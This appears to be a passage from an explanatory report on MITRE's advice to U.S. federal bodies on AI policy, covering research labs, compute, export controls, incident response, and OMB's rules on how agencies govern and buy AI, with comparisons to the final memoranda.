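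| Engage | Spread mature products through industry | Factory maintenance, fraud detection | Offer tax credits, grants and training subsidies |

The scheme is sensible because a laboratory idea and a finished product need different help, but it can be hard to tell which stage a technology has reached. MITRE itself listed medical diagnostic tools both among products already in widespread use and among those that still needed demonstrations to reach the market.

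Its largest proposal was for Federal Frontier Labs, where leading AI companies would work with government and academic researchers on problems that the market neglects. The labs would focus on open science, defense and intelligence, and might, for example, develop models small enough to run on low-power devices. In May, MITRE added that a core role of the labs would be to train specialized models on federal data, in fields such as healthcare. This could produce models that no company could build alone, but it also raises a privacy concern. MITRE had itself observed in 2023 that the public sector holds vast amounts of sensitive data on citizens, often under strict privacy rules. It proposed admitting only vetted researchers to secure facilities, which guards against theft but does not settle whether patients would accept this use of their records.

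MITRE wanted the government to supply computing power quickly by buying self-contained "pods" of exascale computers, which can perform at least a billion billion calculations per second. It said the pods could be working within 12 months of authorization. Some would go to Energy Department laboratories for open research, some to military laboratories or federally funded research and development centers, and some to classified data centers. MITRE did not estimate the cost.

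Security clearances mostly cover federal employees and contractors, and MITRE proposed a similar system for people in critical private industries. The government would finish guidelines for it in 2025 and apply them across its AI partners by 2026. Vetting could make it harder for spies to steal models. It could also keep out some of the many AI researchers in the United States who come from abroad, a drawback that MITRE did not discuss.

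MITRE wanted to replace fixed lists of export-restricted technology with controls that changed as intelligence agencies learned of new threats. It also promised "clear, predictable updates". These aims partly conflict, because a chip company planning years ahead cannot predict a rule that depends on future intelligence.

MITRE also proposed a national strategy for responding to AI incidents. If attackers stole a model or hacked a data center, the priority would be to restore the system and protect intellectual property. If they used AI to attack the power grid, the priority would be to contain the damage and maintain public confidence. Both cases involve an attacker, so an AI system that caused serious damage by accident would fit neither, although MITRE had told NTIA in 2023 that incident reporting should include accidents.

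### What changed after 2023

The word "China" does not appear in MITRE's June or July 2023 answers. The main text of the March 2025 answer mentions China seven times, usually as a reason to move faster. A separate MITRE paper on regulation, from June 2023, had already discussed competition with China at some length, so MITRE seems to have decided that the subject would carry more weight with the new administration.

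In July 2023, MITRE gave "equity" a whole section, with examples such as using AI to find creditworthy borrowers whom banks had overlooked. The word doesn't appear in its March 2025 answer, though MITRE still wanted retraining to reach rural and low-income workers. MITRE also now asked for "minimal, targeted rules". In July 2024 it had wanted an executive order to make systems auditable, but by March 2025 it was asking only for standards and practices. This is a substantive change, because developers can ignore voluntary standards.

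The March answer does not mention the NIST AI Risk Management Framework either, but in May 2025 MITRE again told OSTP to build on the framework and rely on sector regulators. That advice, on the government's research plan, appears in *MITRE Response to 2025 National AI R&D Strategic Plan RFI*, by Garris, Robbins and colleagues. Four of the five people who wrote the 2023 paper on regulation also wrote this response, which helps to explain the continuity.

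### The AI Action Plan

The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan, which appears in AGORA's database of AI policies as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has much in common with MITRE's advice. MITRE had asked for pilot projects, support for early adopters and fewer obstructive rules. The administration called for a "try-first" culture in industry, sandboxes where companies could test AI quickly, and a search for federal regulations that hinder AI. Sector regulators such as the FDA would enable the sandboxes, and regulators would also explore using evaluations when they applied existing law to AI.

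These similarities do not show that MITRE influenced the plan. The White House received over 10,000 comments, according to R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, and OSTP had already signaled in its request that it wanted fewer burdens on companies. It would be better evidence if the plan contained one of MITRE's unusual ideas. MITRE had proposed its pods for computing power, but the administration favored a financial market in computing time, so that startups could avoid long contracts, and wider access for researchers to private companies' machines. The administration did call for secure computing environments for work with restricted federal data, which would serve one purpose of MITRE's proposed labs.

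The administration also pursued policies that MITRE had not suggested in March. It wanted to limit AI funding for states whose AI rules might make the money less effective, and to review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations of AI companies. It told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. Regulators could still use the edited framework as a common base for reliability and security. But in 2023 MITRE had counted equity among the risks that assurance should manage, and regulators who agreed would need another source for some of their guidance.

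In September 2025, OSTP (2025) followed up on the plan by asking the public which federal rules hold back AI. MITRE does not seem to have published a reply.

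## How did MITRE say federal agencies should govern and buy AI?

The government also uses AI in its own work, for example to judge benefit claims and match faces at the border. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can tell agencies how to use AI, and by late 2023 it had released draft guidance for public comment.

### The rules OMB proposed

In November 2023, OMB published a draft memorandum from its director, Shalanda Young. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2023) proposed that every agency appoint a Chief AI Officer within 60 days of the final version. Large agencies would need to give the officer senior-executive rank and set up an AI governance board, with the deputy secretary as chair and the officer as vice-chair. Most agencies would publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses.

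The strictest rules covered rights-impacting AI, which influences decisions such as who gets benefits, a job or asylum, and safety-impacting AI, which influences how things like dams, power grids and vehicles work. By August 1, 2024, agencies would have to follow minimum practices for both kinds or stop using the AI. They would have to weigh its benefits against its risks, test it in realistic conditions, have someone outside the development team review it, and keep monitoring it.

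Agencies using rights-impacting AI would also have to consult the people it affected and test whether it worked worse for some demographic groups. They would generally have to tell people when AI had influenced a decision about them, and offer an appeal. A Chief AI Officer could waive a required practice if it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations.

### How much power should a Chief AI Officer have?

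In its December 5 reply, MITRE (2023) supported dividing duties between the White House and the agencies. It thought a single central body would make decisions without understanding each agency's work, while leaving everything to agencies would duplicate expertise and produce inconsistent results. It also warned that coordination might lapse under a later president, and suggested several kinds of body to maintain it, including a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), the kind of center MITRE runs.

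MITRE called the vague description of the officers' powers "one major gap". It wanted OMB to define a small core of powers that each agency could adjust and expand. The officers would have a say in AI spending but not control a separate AI budget.

Two of MITRE's other requests might have weakened the officers. It asked OMB to make senior-executive rank a goal with a deadline, arguing that very few people had both senior-executive certification and enough knowledge of AI. It also objected to the vice-chair rule, which it said could prevent agencies from using their existing boards. MITRE generally preferred to add AI experts to existing bodies that already managed risk and investment.

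The shortage of candidates was a good reason for a delay, especially with only 60 days to appoint someone. But an officer who has to tell a deputy secretary to shut down a favorite project needs standing as well as knowledge, so the deadline in MITRE's proposal would have mattered. The vice-chair problem seems easier to solve, since an existing board could probably have made the officer its vice-chair for sessions on AI.

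MITRE also thought agencies were underestimating the cost of assurance. It expected large agencies to need a staff office for the Chief AI Officer, and asked OMB to work with Congress on funding. Agencies could save money by using one piece of work to satisfy several overlapping requirements, such as those on AI and privacy. MITRE gave no cost estimate, but said pilot projects were needed to produce one.

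MITRE wanted OMB to explicitly include AI assurance in the memorandum. MITRE uses the term to mean building justified confidence in a system throughout its life. The draft already required many assurance activities, including testing and monitoring. Naming assurance might have helped agencies treat these activities as one continuous job, but it would have added little protection by itself.

Finally, MITRE wanted protection for agencies and staff who had been diligent but whose AI systems still produced bad results. Officials are blamed more often for approving a system that fails than for rejecting one that would have worked. This proposal is easier to defend than MITRE's similar one for companies, because protecting an official need not leave the person harmed without a remedy. For example, an agency can correct a wrongly denied benefit without punishing the official who chose the software.

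### Better than what?

In its responses to OSTP and OMB, MITRE repeated its advice to compare AI with the process it would replace, not with an ideal. In July 2023, it told OSTP that existing methods may have unmeasured biases that could be worse than the AI's. In December, it asked OMB to say explicitly that agencies should judge AI by its improvement over the status quo.

In the same reply, MITRE asked agencies to monitor performance by population group, because a good average can hide bad results for some people. Its example was facial recognition that works well overall but much worse for women of color.

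These two recommendations can point in different directions. In the following invented example, an agency is considering AI to decide benefit claims:

| Group | Share of claims | Error rate now | Error rate with AI | Errors per 1,000 claims now | Errors per 1,000 claims with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 4% | 80 | 32 |
| B | 20% | 10% | 16% | 20 | 32 |
| Everyone | 100% | 10% | 6.4% | 100 | 64 |

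The AI does better than the current process on average, but people in group B would be better off without it. If group B consists of people who send handwritten forms, the agency could use AI for group A and keep its current process for group B. That would produce only 52 errors per 1,000 claims. If the groups are defined by race, treating them differently would probably be illegal, and the agency should improve the AI before using it.

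If the current process instead erred in 7.5% of group A's claims and 20% of group B's, its average error rate would still be 10%, but the same AI would reduce errors for both groups. The AI would still be four times as likely to err on a claim from group B as on one from group A, and an agency that looked only at that gap might reject a system that would help everyone. A sensible rule would therefore be to ask whether each group would see fewer errors than it does now. MITRE did not state this rule, but it follows from combining its two recommendations.

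Comparing AI only with the status quo also ignores other ways the agency might improve. A clearer form or more staff might reduce errors below 6.4%, in which case the AI would be the wrong choice even though it improves on the current process.

### Testing the tests

MITRE also considered the tools that agencies use to check AI. It cited DO-330, an aviation standard that requires engineers to "qualify" certain software tools before relying on them. How much evidence they need depends on how critical the flight software is and whether the tool could introduce an error into that software or fail to detect one. Missing an error matters more if engineers have skipped other checks because they trusted the tool.

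The same problem could arise with AI. An agency might test its benefits system on 10,000 claims generated by another AI program. If none of those claimants has two employers, the system could pass every test and then mishandle thousands of real claims. MITRE considered tool qualification less urgent than checking the deployed systems, but it wanted OMB to introduce the idea.

The invented claims are also synthetic data, which a program generates rather than collects from the world. MITRE wanted any synthetic data or AI used to build or test a rights-impacting or safety-impacting system to meet the same requirements as the system itself. This is reasonable for data that could hide a dangerous failure, but applied literally, it could require a full impact assessment for a minor testing script. DO-330's approach of requiring more evidence where the danger is greater seems better.

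MITRE counted about 500 AI uses in the existing inventories of 21 agencies and found that the level of detail varied widely. It wanted each entry to describe how developers had built the system, how well it performed under different conditions, and what the agency had approved it for. If an officer decided that a system was not rights-impacting or safety-impacting, MITRE wanted the entry to give the reasons.

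Such details would help the public, but they could also help attackers evade a system or recover private information from its training data. MITRE suggested that outside technical reviewers check entries for these dangers. Agencies could then withhold the risky details and publish the rest.

### Starting with easy uses

For generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, MITRE recommended a "crawl, walk, run" approach. An agency would first assess itself with MITRE's AI Maturity Model. The assessment covers six areas: governance and strategy, responsible use, organization, technology, data, and performance. It compares where the agency is with where it wants to be, and identifies obstacles.

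The agency would then choose its projects and plan the changes they required in staff roles, computing and daily work. It would carry out the projects in sequence, moving each from experiment to full operation only when it showed value. MITRE suggested starting with simple tasks such as summarizing meeting notes. Later, AI might turn a plain-language question into a database search or help staff plan a course of action.

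Starting with easy uses lets staff learn while mistakes do little harm. But success with meeting notes is weak evidence that an agency is ready to use AI for decisions about people. The maturity model rates the organization, so even an agency with a high score still needs to test each system.

### Calls for stricter rules

MITRE thought the White House was putting too much emphasis on risk and too little on encouraging agencies to use AI. It suggested that OMB set an example by using AI to help allocate budgets. Many other commenters worried more about the harm agencies might do with AI.

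OMB received 208 written comments, which its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) summarizes without naming the commenters. Some commenters wanted to prohibit predictive policing and emotion recognition. Others wanted to remove exemptions for the Defense Department and intelligence agencies, or feared that agencies would label immigration and policing systems as national security systems to escape the rules. Some wanted time limits on waivers, or no waivers.

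Civil-liberties groups commonly make these demands, but they did not simply oppose the draft. EPIC's *Office of Management and Budget Memorandum on Use of AI in Government* called it "a major step" toward responsible use.

MITRE suggested no substantive changes to the lists of rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses, and it did not ask for bans or fewer exemptions. Its preference for improvement over perfection works best when an AI system does an accepted job with fewer mistakes. It is not a reply to the objection that the government should not do the job at all, for example because predicting who will commit a crime is unjust however accurate the predictions are.

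### What OMB changed

Young (2024) issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, on March 28 under the same title as the draft.

| Issue | MITRE's advice, December 2023 | M-24-10, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior-executive rank | Make it a goal | Still required in large agencies |
| Governance boards | Drop the vice-chair rule if it blocks existing boards | Rule kept; minimum meetings cut from four a year to two |
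| Officer's role in spending | Advise, without controlling a separate budget | Recommend priorities for investment |
| AI assurance | Name it as a building block | Testing and monitoring required, but assurance not named |
| Benefits of AI | Compare with the status quo | Show a measurable benefit or, failing that, that AI suits the task better than "alternative strategies" |
| Results by group | Include in all required monitoring | Required for rights-impacting AI, as in the draft |
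| Tools that test AI | Introduce qualification | No such requirement |
| Synthetic data | Same scrutiny as the system | Draft's clause on errors from AI-generated data removed |
| Reasons for exempting a system | Include in the inventory | Agencies must publish a summary |
| Diligent staff | Protect them | No protection added |

OMB rejected or ignored much of MITRE's advice, and where it did what MITRE asked, other commenters may be the reason. In the draft, agencies that could not measure a benefit had to show that AI was "a good fit" for the task. The final version's comparison with alternatives resembles MITRE's request. But OMB reported that other commenters, who feared the government was promoting AI too eagerly, had asked for agencies to compare AI with non-AI options so that they would not adopt useless AI. MITRE wanted a comparison to keep agencies from rejecting useful AI.

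The requirement to publish reasons is closer to what MITRE requested. Under the draft, officers who decided that a listed use did not need the safeguards had to report this only to OMB. The final version also required agencies to publish a summary of each such decision and each waiver. MITRE had asked for the reasons behind the decisions. OMB said it had made waivers more transparent because commenters thought officers had too much discretion, so MITRE was at most one of several commenters who influenced the change.

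Both versions cite ATLAS, MITRE's catalog of attacks on AI. The citation was already in the draft, so it did not result from MITRE's reply, but it suggests that OMB had learned of MITRE's technical work some other way.

Commenters who wanted stricter rules also had mixed results. OMB declined to ban any uses and kept the exemption for national security systems, which it said the president's order required. It also narrowed one safeguard. The draft barred agencies from using rights-impacting AI if they could not adequately reduce a harmful disparity between groups. The final version required them to stop using it for decisions only if they could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination. In the first invented example above, the draft's wording would have protected group B more.

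### Buying AI

Agencies buy much of their AI, so they depend on vendors for the information they need to follow the rules. OMB had asked about contracts in a separate request, and MITRE (2024) replied on April 29.

MITRE's main advice was to buy AI differently from other products and services. It wanted agencies to make more use of "other transactions", agreements that are exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rules for contracts. Agencies and companies can negotiate the terms of these agreements more freely, which may attract small companies that find the usual process too slow or expensive. MITRE also recommended copying the Defense Department's Tradewinds program, which it said could complete a purchase in 30 to 90 days.

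Speed matters when a model may be outdated before an agency can sign an ordinary contract. But procurement rules are also meant to keep purchases competitive and fair, and MITRE did not discuss what protections agencies might lose. OMB could not have carried out the proposal alone, because agencies need authority from Congress to use these agreements.

MITRE wanted vendors to provide a parts list for each AI system, modeled on the "software bill of materials" that lists a program's components. The list would include the system's training data. If researchers found that a popular data set contained stolen medical records, an agency could check its lists to see which of its systems were trained on it.

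Some companies would resist. According to OMB, commenters on the earlier draft had said that fully documenting huge training sets was infeasible and could expose trade secrets. OMB compromised in M-24-10 by accepting "sufficient descriptive information" from a vendor when an agency could not get the data itself. A parts list could work similarly, with vendors naming the data sets without handing them over.

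MITRE proposed that the government own the data it supplies and the results it gets back, while the vendor keeps its algorithm. It said standard licenses might be enough for low-risk products, but agencies should negotiate access to important components of high-stakes systems. MITRE also wanted vendors to give scientists and regulators enough information to determine what safety testing the vendors had done. In support, it cited OMB's memorandum M-24-10, which had already recommended much of this, including rights over government data and test results for generative AI.

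In this reply, MITRE was also more critical of weak safeguards than it had been in December. It warned that M-24-10's minimum practices were "likely to also become maximum practices" unless OMB gave more direction. It cited experience with privacy assessments, which agencies made as bland as they could when given little guidance. MITRE wanted OMB to supply a model template, and suggested assurance cases and audits for some rights-impacting systems. This position was close to that of the commenters who wanted stricter rules, although MITRE still did not ask for bans.

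### The rules since 2025

OMB later issued M-24-18, a separate memorandum on buying AI. President Trump's order of January 2025 directed OMB to revise M-24-10, according to Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). On April 3, 2025, Russell Vought, who had succeeded Young as OMB's director, replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers procurement. Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction* explains that the two new memoranda rescinded both earlier ones and continued to exempt national security systems.

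Agencies still need Chief AI Officers, governance boards and AI strategies, according to Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-21 Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance*. They must also manage the risks of "high-impact" AI, a term that replaces the two categories in M-24-10.

The new emphasis on adoption resembles MITRE's advice of December 2023. The White House (2025) announcement of the memoranda quoted Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, who blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". MITRE had made a similar complaint about procurement, but the president's order is a simpler explanation for the change than MITRE's advice.

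M-25-21 appears to still be in force in late 2026. That year, the Federation of American Scientists described it as more flexible than M-24-10 and more dependent on agencies' own choices. MITRE had asked for flexibility, but it had also warned that agencies do little more than the minimum without detailed guidance.

The Federation also found that agencies and vendors struggled to combine AI guidance with ordinary procurement rules. They were often unsure when in a purchase they should assess risks. For privacy and civil liberties, MITRE had recommended in April 2024 that agencies finish a meaningful assessment before they acquire or accept a system.
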